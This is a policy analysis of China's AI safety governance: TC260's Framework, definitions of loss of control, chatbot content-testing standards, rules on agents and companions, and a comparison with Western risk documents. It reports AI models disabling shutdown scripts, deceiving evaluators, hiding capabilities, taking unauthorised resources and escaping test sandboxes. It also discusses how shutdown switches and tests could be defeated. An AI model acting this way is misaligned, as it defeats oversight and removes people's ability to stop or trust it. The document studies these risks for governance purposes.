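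A new appendix set out fundamental principles for trustworthy AI. According to Sheehan and Singer, it addresses loss of control first, with an instruction to build human control into the critical stages of AI systems so that people keep the "final decision-making authority". It also covers value alignment. The appendix appears again in version 3.0 as Appendix 3, where OhmyNews found that the principles of trustworthy AI include respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. Those two principles have little to do with whether people can control a machine, since "trustworthy" here covers relations between governments as well as the behaviour of software.

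The countermeasures in version 2.0 are more specific than those of 2024:

- "Circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for use in extreme situations. A circuit breaker would stop a system automatically when something crosses a limit, while one-click control would let a person stop it at once.
- Regular tests by developers to judge whether a model could pose a risk of loss of control.
- Monitoring and emergency response, to prevent loss-of-control incidents and keep any that happen from getting worse.

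Two Chinese scholars wrote commentaries on why these changes matter. One of them, Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity specialist at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the treatment of extreme risks one of the most important updates. In the passage Sheehan and Singer translate, he says version 2.0 brought existential risks "into policy considerations". His examples are the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and AI that evolves uncontrollable behaviour.

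According to Jiang's summary, Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, claimed on the CAC's website that the core objective had changed from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control, which he called a "major leap" in the logic of governance. He thought version 2.0 extended AI safety governance beyond familiar subjects such as harmful content to the long-term survival of humanity.

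Wang's claim seems too strong. Version 2.0 kept the entries on content and added to many others, so control became one objective among several. His laboratory also works on the risks of the most advanced models, and he may have given those passages more weight than a censor or a bank regulator would. Hong's wording is more careful, because a government can consider a risk without doing much about it. The commentaries are still useful evidence that the CAC didn't find talk of losing control of AI embarrassing or alarmist. It published Wang's, and according to The Straits Times, an expert interpretation on its site also discussed a possible "AI breaking loose" scenario.

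### How version 3.0 divides the problem

In version 3.0, TC260 treats misbehaviour by current models and escape from human control as different classes of risk. It lists the misbehaviour among the inherent risks of models, under the heading "behaviour that deviates from expectations". To complete a task, a model may break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get around security protections. It may also deceive the people evaluating it, hide what it can do or refuse a user's instructions.

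Both earlier versions of the framework described a future loss-of-control scenario that began with AI acquiring outside resources. The 2026 text attributes the same behaviour to a model that is only trying to finish its work, without requiring self-awareness or a sudden leap in capability.

TC260 reports the disabled shutdown scripts and the break-ins in a box beside the entry. It says that as models become more autonomous, such behaviour could make safety constraints fail and let systems evade human intervention. According to TC260, this challenges people's ability to control an AI system's operation, their ability to interrupt it, and the validity of safety test results.

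These cases are loss of control only in the weak sense, since the models acted outside their limits but people could still stop them in the end. But they are much closer to the strong sense than a car with a faulty sensor is, because an operator can usually deal with a malfunction by switching the system off. A model that resists being switched off removes that option.

TC260 keeps escape from human control in the derivative class. After listing the class's wider effects on society, it adds cautiously that AI "may even" (甚至可能) escape human control. Separating escape from deception makes sense for engineers, who can test a model for deception today but can't test it for a future attempt to gain power. The drawback is that deception may be an early sign of escape, and the document puts the two in different classes.

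The principle on preventing loss of control also changed. In version 2.0, it referred to risks that threaten human survival. The 2026 principle gives the uncontrolled behaviour of AI agents as its example of a prominent risk, and calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Human survival is still mentioned in another principle. TC260 seems to have wanted a more immediate example, and the break-ins of 2026 provided one.

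The weak sense of loss of control also appears in the entry on groups of robots and connected vehicles. The entry lists one machine going out of control (单体失控), flaws in shared protocols, and malicious devices as possible triggers of a wider failure.

### Recursive self-improvement

The preface to version 3.0 also raises a worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to make better AI, which then helps to make AI that is better still. It says that AI has "already shown" a self-accelerating tendency, in which models and algorithms learn, optimise and improve themselves. It calls for "attention and vigilance" over whether the speed and direction of this development will exceed what humans can foresee and control.

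TC260 presents the acceleration as under way but leaves open whether humans will lose control of it. The preface proposes no measure to address this concern, such as a limit on how much of its research a company may hand over to AI.

The passage also describes a different way of losing control, in which AI research as a whole moves too fast for companies or governments to understand what they are building. This could happen even if every system obeyed its instructions, whereas in the earlier scenario a single system escapes its operators' control. Self-improvement could also explain the sudden leap in version 2.0, though the preface doesn't make that connection.

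### Chinese definitions of the term

The Framework had used *shikong* (loss of control) for more than a year before Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy tried to define it in a glossary project. Li Qiang (2025), a specialist in military law at China University of Political Science and Law, wrote the entry in *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* and found no established definition of AI loss of control in Chinese writing.

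He starts from the ordinary meaning of control, which is to keep something within bounds, and adds that control requires the ability to assess a thing accurately and correct its course. Losing control is then the failure to do this. It has two dimensions, one about the system and one about the people:

- the AI system fails to operate in line with the objectives that humans intended; or
- humans are unable to exercise effective oversight and intervention over its operation.

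Li cites the self-awareness passage of version 2.0, but his definition leaves out awareness, power-seeking and any competition with humanity. This makes it easier to use, because an investigator can check whether a system's operators were able to intervene and doesn't have to decide whether the system was conscious.

But the word "or" makes the definition very broad. A translation program that misreads a contract fails to do what its users intended, so it meets the first condition even though anyone can shut it down. The second condition is closer to the strong sense, but it also covers a trading program that is too fast for a person to correct. Western researchers have had the same problem. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* describes a scheme that separates deviation from "bounded" and "strict" loss of control, and similar distinctions would help with Li's definition.

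Li also lists some narrower meanings. A 2025 white paper on agent safety defines "behavioural loss of control" as an agent leaving its preset course, with unpredictable physical consequences, because of misaligned goals, poor resource management or drift as it evolves. Version 2.0's passage on weapons uses *shikong* to describe dangerous knowledge reaching extremists. This is a different problem, because the AI does exactly what its user asks.

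Li's most original suggestion is that two tests from international law could apply to AI by analogy. Courts use these tests to decide when a state is responsible for an armed group. The "overall control" test requires the state to help organise, coordinate or plan the group's military actions, as well as finance, train, equip or support it. The "effective control" test is stricter and requires proof that the state gave direct orders for the acts in question.

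Suppose a company trains an agent, gives it tools and plans its work, and the agent breaks into another firm's computers to finish the job. The company had overall control of the agent but not effective control of the break-in, because nobody ordered it. This distinction separates the question of who was in charge of the system from the question of who chose the harmful act, which people often confuse after an incident. It is less useful for prevention, because a company could have either kind of control and still be unable to stop the next break-in.

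Popular Chinese usage has moved in a similar direction. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an internal test and reached the live systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. He Yi (2026) called the incident an out-of-control escape in *AI失控，反噬开始*, an article for the magazine Nanfengchuang, and added that it didn't mean AI had "awakened". The article also accused American companies of spreading fear of an AI awakening to justify their own hold on the technology.

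Yangcheng Evening News' *AI失控不代表其产生自主意识* ("AI loss of control does not mean it has developed autonomous consciousness", 2026) relayed a similar explanation from the state broadcaster's website. An expert said that researchers had only given a model a task and the model had planned and carried out the steps itself, so autonomous attacks were goal-driven behaviour.

Both accounts seem right about the incidents, but they could reassure readers too much, because a system that pursues a harmless goal by attacking whatever is in its way is dangerous whether or not it is aware of anything.

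### Planning for an AI "Chernobyl"

The most pessimistic Chinese treatment of the subject is *From second-order prevention to fourth-order avoidance* (2025), by Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. Weng argues that China should prepare for an AI disaster comparable to the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant. A major state research grant on national security law supported the work.

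Weng objects that most writing on AI safety treats AI like any other social risk, where officials watch a danger develop and then try to limit the harm. In his view, this approach pays too little attention to the source of the danger and assumes that the danger ends once the harm has occurred. AI can make decisions too quickly for people to interrupt, and an early error can cause a series of later ones. He therefore wants officials to examine the system before harm occurs and to plan for consequences that continue afterwards.

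In his worst case, AI escapes human control and causes values, science and technology, and social order to collapse together. He argues that planners must treat this as certain rather than unlikely, because people's ability to predict how AI will evolve is fundamentally limited. He says planners should then ask what would still protect society if the system kept getting worse after crossing the safety threshold.

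The measures that follow are unusually concrete:

- Monitors should watch how a system reaches its decisions as well as what it produces.
- Critical AI systems should have physical cut-off devices that work independently of the software, like a breaker in an electrical circuit.
- Models that can write code on their own should undergo monthly audits.
- Cities should keep a basic offline system that can maintain water and electricity if the advanced one becomes unsafe.
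- If an extreme risk appears in one region, authorities should be able to freeze certain functions of similar systems worldwide until they have been assessed.

Weng ends by suggesting that some people in critical fields should live entirely apart from AI, so that no AI could learn how they think and humanity would keep a last means of resistance. He admits that the idea sounds like science fiction, and he models it on the "Wallfacers" in *The Three-Body Problem*, Liu Cixin's novels about an alien invasion.

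Assuming the worst is a reasonable way to design a safeguard, just as engineers give a building a fire exit without knowing the probability of a fire. But it is a poor way to decide how much to spend, because a planner who treats every conceivable catastrophe as certain has no basis for choosing between them. The global freeze is the weakest of the measures because it would require governments to give one another power over their AI systems, and nobody could impose it on open-weight models that people run privately.

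The nuclear comparison has critics in China as well. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, warn that analogies with nuclear technology exaggerate the similarities and overlook differences in how the two technologies work and affect the world. They also think a Cold War picture of two superpowers leaves out other actors. They are writing about international governance and not answering Weng, but the point bears on his freeze because a model can run in thousands of places at once, unlike the Chernobyl reactor, which was in one known location.

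Weng's paper shows that a student at the Party's own school can publish a detailed plan for dealing with AI that escapes control, with state funding, in a Chinese policy journal. It doesn't show that the leadership shares his view. Most of his examples are ordinary failures, such as a self-driving car misreading a road sign or a medical system making a fatal diagnosis.

### Is escape a working policy category?

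Chinese officials probably now treat loss of control in the strong sense as more than a philosophical worry. It has been on TC260's list for two years, through two revisions. According to The Straits Times, Xi told the World AI Conference in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control", and asked the authorities to pay close attention to intrinsic and derivative risks. TC260's Framework uses the same terms, and had added the derivative class only ten months earlier. It isn't clear whether Xi's speechwriters took the terms from TC260.

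The Party also has a political reason to worry about loss of control. Sheehan and Singer observe that an AI that escaped human control would also escape the Party's control. That would be hard to dismiss as just a technical problem, because the holistic national security concept is built on Party leadership.

For officials to work with a category, they have to be able to tell whether a system falls under it, and someone has to act when one does. Loss of control in the strong sense doesn't meet that standard yet. Li found no settled definition of the term in late 2025. The instruction to test models for it, as he quotes it, sets no threshold, and circuit breakers are only a proposal for "extreme situations" that the quoted passages don't describe.

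The official summaries of version 3.0 for a Chinese audience also give loss of control little attention. Xinhua's release notice mentioned keeping AI safe and controllable, but not the possibility of escape. CCTV's account of the main points did not mention loss of control. By contrast, the Foreign Ministry spokesman who cited version 3.0 in response to the American warnings spoke of the need to prevent AI from "getting out of control", PTI reported. A summary can't include everything, and state media did cover the subject later that month, but an editor who thought escape was the main news would probably have mentioned it.

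Version 3.0 also gives more space to managing agents than to escape. In its Chinese text, the appendix on managing agents takes up nine pages, while the countermeasures for all derivative risks, which include jobs, energy use and education as well as escape, take up about one. The joint policy on agents from May 2026 uses the phrase "operational loss of control" and asks developers to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, which fits the weak sense of the term.

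Chinese policy therefore relies mostly on the weak sense of loss of control, and treats escape as a recognised but distant possibility. But the weak sense has broadened. In 2024 it meant a system that broke down or came under attack, and by 2026 it also included models that deceive their testers and resist being shut down. As a result, officials who never think about AI taking over may still fund much of the research that would help to prevent it.

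### Would the remedies work?

The measures in the three versions would be more effective against a misbehaving system running on its operator's computers than against one that had copied itself elsewhere. The table compares the two situations.

| Measure | System still on its operator's computers | System that has copied itself elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency controls in key sectors (1.0) | Limit the damage where the system is in use | Help hospitals and utilities keep going, but don't reach the copies |
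| Human final decision (2.0) | Works if the system needs approval for the dangerous step | The system no longer has to ask |
| Circuit breakers and one-click control (2.0) | Work if the system can't alter the switch | Stop only the copies that the operator controls |
| Developer tests (2.0) | May find the problem before release | Too late for this system |
| Monitoring and early warning (2.0 and 3.0) | May catch unusual behaviour in time | May show where the system has spread |

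Even the middle column depends on conditions that version 3.0 gives reasons to doubt. A one-click control may not work if the model can tamper with the mechanism behind it, and some models have modified or disabled their shutdown scripts. The operator would need a switch that the model can't reach through software, which is the purpose of Weng's physical cut-off. Tests are also unreliable if a model can recognise them and hide its abilities, because a good result could then come from a model that is capable enough to appear safe.

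Open-weight models are harder still to shut down. The Straits Times reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a testing sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute in August 2026. Moonshot had published the model's weights in late July. If a model like this turned out to be seriously dangerous, the company could shut down its own service but not the copies other people had downloaded, which would be beyond its control even if the model never escaped.

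Developers would therefore have to prevent escape in the strong sense almost entirely in advance, by noticing the signs and holding the model back. Remedies for what comes afterwards are much less developed, in China and elsewhere. Gruetzemacher (2026), of the Transformative Futures Institute, finds very little work anywhere on what to do once an AI system is operating outside human control. He divides the task into response, which means containing the system and neutralising the threat, and resilience, which means having infrastructure and institutions that can withstand it.

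Under that division, the single remedy from 2024 seems more useful than it first did. Emergency controls in hospitals and power companies, combined with version 1.0's advice that key users be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods, could keep essential services running while someone else tried to stop an escaped AI. The controls wouldn't stop the AI themselves, and TC260 never says who would try to.

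## Which AI risks have led to binding rules and emergency plans?

Political content has led to the most demanding rules. Before a company offers a chatbot to the Chinese public, it must test whether the model produces material that the Party forbids. Binding rules also cover labels on AI-generated content, personal data, and services that simulate human companionship. A mandatory standard on AI agents is in preparation. No published rule appears to require developers to test whether a model could help someone make a weapon or could escape human control.

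| Text | Date | Legal form | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Information Protection Law | In force November 2021 | Law | Personal data |
| Generative AI measures | In force August 2023 | Departmental rule | Political and other forbidden content |
| Labelling standard, GB 45438-2025 | In force September 2025 | Mandatory standard | AI content that passes as real |
| Emergency guide for generative AI | Issued September 2025 | Guidance | Incidents in AI services |
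| Generative AI safety standard, GB/T 45654-2025 | In force November 2025 | Recommended standard | 31 content and service risks |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | In force January 2026 | Law | AI development and oversight in general |
| Agent policy | Issued May 2026 | Policy document | Growth and control of agents |
| Measures on human-like AI services | In force July 2026 | Departmental rule | Emotional dependence, protection of minors |
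| Agent safety standard | Due around the end of 2027 | Mandatory standard, in drafting | Security of agents |

### Political content came first

The CAC had already regulated recommendation algorithms and deepfakes when ChatGPT appeared. In July 2023, it and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect that August. Chinese companies delayed chatbot launches for months while the CAC finished the rules, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Those companies were trying to catch up with American rivals, so the delay had a commercial cost, which the government accepted.

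Article 17 of the measures requires a security assessment and a filing with the regulator for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024) sets out how to do the assessment. The Standardization Administration of China published a national standard with the same title in 2025.

Neither text is formally binding, since the first, from 2024, is a technical document and the second is a recommended standard. But the standard is hard to ignore in practice because a company needs an assessment report to file its chatbot. TC260 wrote the 2024 document for that purpose. A company that assessed itself needed signatures from its legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety and legal parts of the work. It could use a different safety measure if it proved that the measure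 worked equally well.

Both texts list the same 31 risks in the same order:

- content that violates "socialist core values" (8 risks)
- discrimination (9)
- commercial violations, such as copyright infringement (5)
- violations of other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation (7)
- inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services, such as medicine (2)

The list begins with incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system, followed by harm to national security, interests and image, and then separatism. But the same group includes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, pornography and false information, which content moderators in many countries would recognise.

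Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the Standardization Administration's draft of the national standard and concluded that it focused mainly on content the Party finds objectionable. CSET included hate speech, defamation and copyright infringement in this category, along with criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. Although politics comes first, content control in this sense covers much more than political censorship.

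### What a chatbot has to pass before release

Under the 2025 standard, a company that wants to release a Chinese-language chatbot to the public first has to check the chatbot's training data. It samples each source, such as a website, and rejects the source if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It then filters what remains.

The company also needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which it should update every week, and three banks of test questions, which it should update every month:

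- at least 2,000 questions that cover all 31 risks and could provoke a bad answer
- at least 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse
- at least 500 questions that it should not refuse

The last bank has to include questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". For instance, a chatbot might refuse to help write a leaflet calling for the overthrow of the government, but it should explain how the National People's Congress works. This stops companies from passing the test with a model that refuses to discuss China at all.

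The company then draws samples and counts the results. The last column shows how many failures each pass mark allows in the smallest permitted sample.

| Check | Smallest sample | Pass mark | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable | 160 items |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable | 2 in every 100 items |
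| Answers, checked by people | 1,000 answers | 90% free of all 31 risks | 100 answers |
| Answers, checked by software | 1,000 answers | 90% free of all 31 risks | 100 answers |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 15 answered |
| Questions it should not refuse | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 15 refused |

The pass mark for the censorship test is 90 percent, but the questions are meant to provoke bad answers, so ordinary users should see far fewer of them. The test also applies to the model's output before any other processing, and the company can add a filter to catch some of the remaining bad answers.

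The 90 percent pass mark applies to all the risks combined. If a company includes only the minimum of 50 questions for each of the eight risks in the first group, those risks account for 400 of the 2,000 questions. A random sample of 1,000 would then contain about 200 of them. The chatbot could answer half of those badly and still pass, provided it made no other mistakes.

The refusal test makes that far less likely, because it concentrates on the first two groups. The standard also requires at least 200 keywords for each risk in the first group and 100 for each kind of discrimination, but sets no minimum for the other 14 risks. These minimums are better evidence of priority than the order of the list, because meeting them costs companies money.

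It is less clear how strictly regulators enforce these rules. In its introduction to the 2025 standard, CSET doubts that the more stringent parts are enforceable, given the fierce competition and how quickly companies update their models. The authorities also have other tools. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, describes Chinese AI regulation in its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) as a chain of algorithm filing, security assessment and special campaigns. One 2025 campaign targeted the abuse of AI.

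### A warning that disappeared

In the 2024 document, TC260 also warned about extreme risks, more than six months before version 1.0 of the Framework. It told providers to watch for long-term risks and be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. It also told them to focus on the possible use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons.

The warning about weapons and self-copying AI had little practical effect, because none of the 31 risks covered these dangers and no test measured them. When the requirements became a national standard in 2025, the drafters kept the tests for political content but removed the warning. They may have removed it because no assessor could check it, and by then the Framework covered the same dangers. But they could have added a test instead.

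### Labels, personal data and artificial companions

The clearest example of a binding technical rule is the Standardization Administration of China's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025). The authorities issued it on 28 February 2025, and it took effect on 1 September, along with a companion rule from the CAC and three other bodies. The standard covers explicit labels, which people can see or hear, and implicit labels, which are hidden in a file's data.

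Labels help the state counter fraud and ordinary deception as well as political rumours. Compliance has been uneven. In January 2026, the academy found that short-video platforms still carried a lot of unlabelled AI content, partly because detecting hidden labels was inaccurate and expensive.

China already had a general law on personal data when chatbots arrived, and the 2025 standard applies that law's principles to training data. A company needs people's consent, or another legal basis, to train on their personal information, and separate consent for sensitive information. Assessors sample at least 1,000 items, or 10 percent of the data containing personal information, and every item must meet the requirement. On paper, this is stricter than the 90 percent mark for answers. A company that collects text from millions of web pages would find it very hard to comply, and CSET's doubts about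 enforcement seem most justified here.

The standard also requires a company that trains on what users type to let them turn this off. The setting should take no more than four clicks to reach.

Rules for human-like AI services are more recent. By January 2026, the CAC had published draft measures that the academy described as China's first systematic rules for AI companionship. The final measures took effect on 15 July 2026. According to a South China Morning Post report that month, ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable human-like custom agents before that date. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported a ban on AI partners for minors.

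The companionship rules mainly address harm to the user, such as a lonely teenager becoming dependent on a chatbot. The authorities also have a wider interest in social stability and in how young people grow up. But the rules are hard to explain as political censorship, because a chatbot that causes this dependence may never mention politics.

### Agents and a new mandatory standard

On 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the state economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a joint policy on AI agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) presented it as part of the national drive to use AI throughout the economy. The policy lists "operational loss of control", in the weak sense, as a security risk. In the CAC's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development*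 (2026), a CAC official named the dangers as leaks of private data, unauthorised operations and uncontrolled behaviour.

Under the policy, developers should detect and stop improper behaviour, and users should know what an agent decides by itself and keep the final decision. These measures are "implementation opinions", a type of policy document that normally relies on other texts for penalties, although The Standard calls them "rules".

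The same policy encourages companies to deploy agents quickly. The CAC official cited the State Council's target of more than 70 percent adoption for agents and other new AI applications by 2027. Officials also see the industry as strategically important. PolicyCN's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* notes that Chinese authorities had blocked a foreign takeover of the agent company Manus just over two weeks earlier.

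A binding rule may follow fairly soon. On 27 June, seven weeks after the policy, the Standardization Administration of China ordered work on a mandatory standard for the security of agent applications (*国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知*, 2026). TC260 has 18 months to complete it, so it should be ready around the end of 2027. China Mobile, an electronics standards institute and the national computer emergency centre are drafting it. The order also provides for an English version.

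The other 28 projects in the order include heated tobacco, hedge trimmers and electric wheelchairs. This puts agents under the ordinary product safety system, in which the state sets minimum requirements that manufacturers must meet. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Reuters that the agent standard would be the first mandatory one in the world.

In mid-September 2026, Reuters described the standard as still in drafting. TC260 has meanwhile issued or proposed several voluntary texts:

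- guidelines for organisations that deploy or use agents, issued on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines* (2026)
- a draft guide on how agents interact with one another and with outside tools, which was open for comment from 29 July to 12 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Network Security Standard Practice Guide on AI Agent Interaction Security Requirements* (2026)

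A separate series of eight national documents, GB/Z 185-2026, covers how agents identify, find and communicate with each other. The documents are mostly about making agents from different companies work together. Ma (2026), in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*, calls them guidance documents. About 30 organisations, led by the same electronics standards institute, wrote them.

These texts suggest that the mandatory standard will deal with identity, permissions, tools and human approval. It could prevent many of the failures that worry Chinese regulators now. But it would apply to agent applications, so it may not cover a powerful model that a company is still testing internally.

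### A benchmark and a law that add little so far

In July 2026, the journalist Richard Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that one of the industry ministry's research centres was also recruiting companies and experts to build an AI safety benchmark. The plan covers content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. The centre intends to combine automated attacks on models with human checks, and to test for hallucinations, data leaks and "jailbreaks", which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards.

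The benchmark would cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the generative AI standard. The research centre also helped draft that standard, so it is probably using the same list. If so, the benchmark would improve the testing of known content risks without adding tests for weapons or loss of control. No published rule yet requires companies to pass it.

The amended Cybersecurity Law has more legal force but is less specific about risks. Its article on AI, in force since 1 January 2026, commits the state to supporting research, training data and computing infrastructure, and to improving ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article doesn't specify which risks companies should test for or when they should withhold a model. It mainly gives ministries a statutory basis for writing more specific rules later.

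The State Council's 2026 legislative plan called for faster work on laws for the "healthy development" of AI, including rules on data, algorithms and computing power, according to PolicyCN.

### Emergency plans

Xi called for AI emergency response systems in April 2025, two months after the National Emergency Response Plan came out. The plan covers AI incidents, but its classification of emergencies has no separate class for AI and doesn't mention AI among its examples.

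The text printed by Zhengzhou Daily (2025) classifies cybersecurity, network data and information security incidents as accidents, alongside fires, transport accidents and nuclear accidents. If an AI system disabled a power grid, the incident would probably fall into this class. If terrorists used AI to attack people, officials would more naturally treat the attack as a public security emergency. An AI-assisted biological attack could also fall into the public health class.

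The plan recognizes that different kinds of emergency often occur together or cause further ones, and it instructs officials to coordinate their response. The lack of a separate class for AI emergencies is therefore a minor gap once people are visibly getting hurt. It matters more beforehand, when someone has to notice that a model is behaving dangerously and decide that this counts as an emergency.

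TC260 has produced a more specific text for AI companies, its emergency response guide for generative AI services. The guide explains how to classify and grade incidents and sets out technical and management measures for responding to them, according to Lexis China's *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025). It is voluntary and covers services, which the generative AI standard defines as those offered to the public. A model that broke out of a company's internal tests, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026, might not fit that definition.

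The Chinese government doesn't appear to have published a national emergency plan specifically for AI or reported a national drill for an AI disaster, though it may have prepared a plan or held a drill privately. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* suggests that developers could fill part of the gap with frontier safety policies, under which a company tests for dangerous capabilities before release and decides in advance what to do if it finds them. The paper argues that these policies closely match the preventive stages of China's emergency system. The idea is sensible, since prevention matters most when a model can't be recalled, but it is a proposal that places no duty on companies.

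### Does the Framework lead to rules?

In January 2025, TC260 drafted a standards plan, the AI Safety Standards System, to connect the Framework with technical standards. Sheehan and Singer point to the labelling standards as an early result.

The dates weaken that example, because the Framework recorded a labelling policy that was already under way. TC260 had published a guide to labelling AI content in 2023, a year before the Framework. The mandatory standard came out only about a month after the draft plan, so most of the work on it must have come earlier. The Framework also recorded existing policy on chatbots. TC260-003 appeared in February 2024 and a draft of the national standard followed in May, both before the Framework.

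In other cases, the framework came first, as expected. Version 1.0 called for emergency plans in September 2024, and TC260 drafted its emergency guide that December. Version 2.0 discussed emotional dependence in September 2025, and the CAC drafted rules on artificial companions within about four months. Public concern probably contributed to those rules too. The academy illustrates the harm with a lawsuit in which the parents of a 16-year-old American blamed ChatGPT for his suicide.

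The joint policy on agents and the order for a mandatory standard both came before version 3.0 of the Framework, the first version to give agents a separate group of risks. The same officials and experts work on many of these texts, so it makes more sense to see the Framework and the rules as products of one discussion than to treat the Framework as a list of future regulations.

### Is content control still the first priority?

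In October 2025, Sheehan and Singer identified political content as the core driver of China's binding AI rules, and they didn't expect that emphasis to change.

China's generative AI measures delayed products, and the associated tests give political content the most detailed treatment. CSET found the same emphasis in a draft companion standard on training data, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*. CSET's introduction to the draft says that it counted censoring criticism of Party rule as part of safety, along with preventing physical harm and disinformation.

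Content control is still the most developed part of the system, but it no longer accounts for most of the new work in 2026. The rules on artificial companions are binding and mostly address harm to users. The planned agent standard will be mandatory, while the chatbot standard is only recommended. MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) notes that the agent standard would extend Chinese rules beyond content and training data to systems that act autonomously.

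How easy a risk is to regulate also affects how soon rules for it appear. The CAC began as an internet censor, so it already had the staff, legal powers and lists of forbidden subjects for content rules. Chatbots were already on sale or close to it, and anyone can check their output by typing a question and reading the answer. Weapons misuse and escape from human control are much harder to measure. The academy notes that companies struggle to calculate the probability of someone using AI to make biological or chemical weapons. So even a regulator who took those dangers very seriously might have started with content.

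But ease doesn't fully explain why weapons misuse was left out. The 2025 standard already requires a bank of questions that a chatbot should refuse, with at least 20 for each risk in the first two groups. TC260 could easily have added 20 questions about making nerve agents or growing dangerous viruses. Some companies may test for this anyway, and a question about weapons could fall under "other content prohibited by laws". A refusal test would also reveal little about what a model can do once someone removes its safeguards. Still, it would have been a first step, and TC260 had itself named the danger in 2024. The omission suggests that TC260 considered weapons misuse less urgent for public chatbots than subversion or discrimination.

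## How do China's priorities compare with Western assessments?

Chinese and Western documents describe many of the same AI risks, including cyberattacks, help with weapons and loss of control. The requirements for companies differ more. China makes chatbot companies test for forbidden political content before release, while the European Union concentrates on dangerous capabilities in the most advanced models. The American and British governments impose fewer requirements on AI companies at the national level, and the two governments' public assessments differ from each other almost as much as they differ from China's.

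### Which documents are comparable?

The Framework's closest American counterpart is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Both are voluntary. NIST describes four things an organisation should do about AI risk (govern, map, measure and manage) and leaves the organisation to identify the risks it faces, whereas TC260 starts with a list of hazards. NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI does list twelve risks, including harmful bias and information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

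The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is narrower and more demanding. Signing is voluntary, but the law behind it, the EU AI Act, applies to companies either way. The code's safety and security chapter covers only the most advanced models. It lists four "systemic risks" that every signatory has to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.

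China's 2025 white paper on national security is harder to pair with a Western document. The closest American text is the Annual Threat Assessment (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026), a report to Congress that deals mainly with threats in the coming year. The assessment is an intelligence product and the white paper explains a doctrine, but both are public statements of what the state considers dangerous. Each has a short passage on AI. The top concerns for the homeland in the American assessment are organised crime, drugs, migration, Islamist ideology and terrorism, competition between major powers, and weapons of mass destruction.

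Neither document ranks threats neutrally. The white paper puts political security first because the Party's doctrine does. Critics accused US intelligence agencies of shaping the American assessment to fit White House messaging, according to The Standing's *Gabbard's 2026 threat assessment drops climate and foreign election-interference analysis* (2026).

China's emergency plan corresponds to Britain's National Risk Register. The latest edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July and is the public version of a classified assessment. It is meant for emergency planners, so it is a poor guide to the full range of British officials' views on AI. A separate AI risk register, kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, would be a better match for TC260's Framework. Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) said in *Artificial Intelligence*,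 a written answer to Parliament, that it covers AI risks to national security, defence, the economy and society.

### Eight risks side by side

In the table, "advice" means voluntary measures, "duty" means something signatories of the EU code must do, and "scored" means the British government has estimated likelihood and impact. The white paper and the emergency plan are missing because they mostly discuss AI in general terms.

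| Risk | TC260's Framework 3.0 | EU code | U.S. Intelligence Community, section on AI | UK government's risk register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political content | Advice | Duty, for large-scale manipulation only | Absent | Scored, as interference in democracy |
| Cyberattack | Advice | Duty | Named | Scored, with AI as an aggravating factor |
| CBRN misuse | Advice | Duty | Absent | Scored, but not as an AI risk |
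| Loss of control | Advice | Duty | Named | No entry |
| Labour | Advice | No specific duty | Absent | No entry |
| Discrimination | Advice | Named, as a matter of fundamental rights | Absent | No entry |
| Supply chain | Advice | Absent | Named | Named, as a long-term risk |
| Foreign misuse of AI | Advice | No separate duty | Named | Named, as state cyberattacks and disinformation |

The Framework is the only one of the four documents with an entry in every row. This reflects its broad scope more than the level of concern about each risk, because a committee writing a general guide has little reason to leave anything out. The American and British documents have a different purpose, and a gap in either may only mean that another agency deals with the subject. American intelligence agencies, for instance, cover weapons of mass destruction in a separate section from AI.

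The duties are a better guide to priorities. China's chatbot standard tests for political content but not for weapons or loss of control, so a chatbot could meet it without anyone having checked whether it can help make a nerve agent. The EU code has duties on both of those dangers and no list of forbidden opinions.

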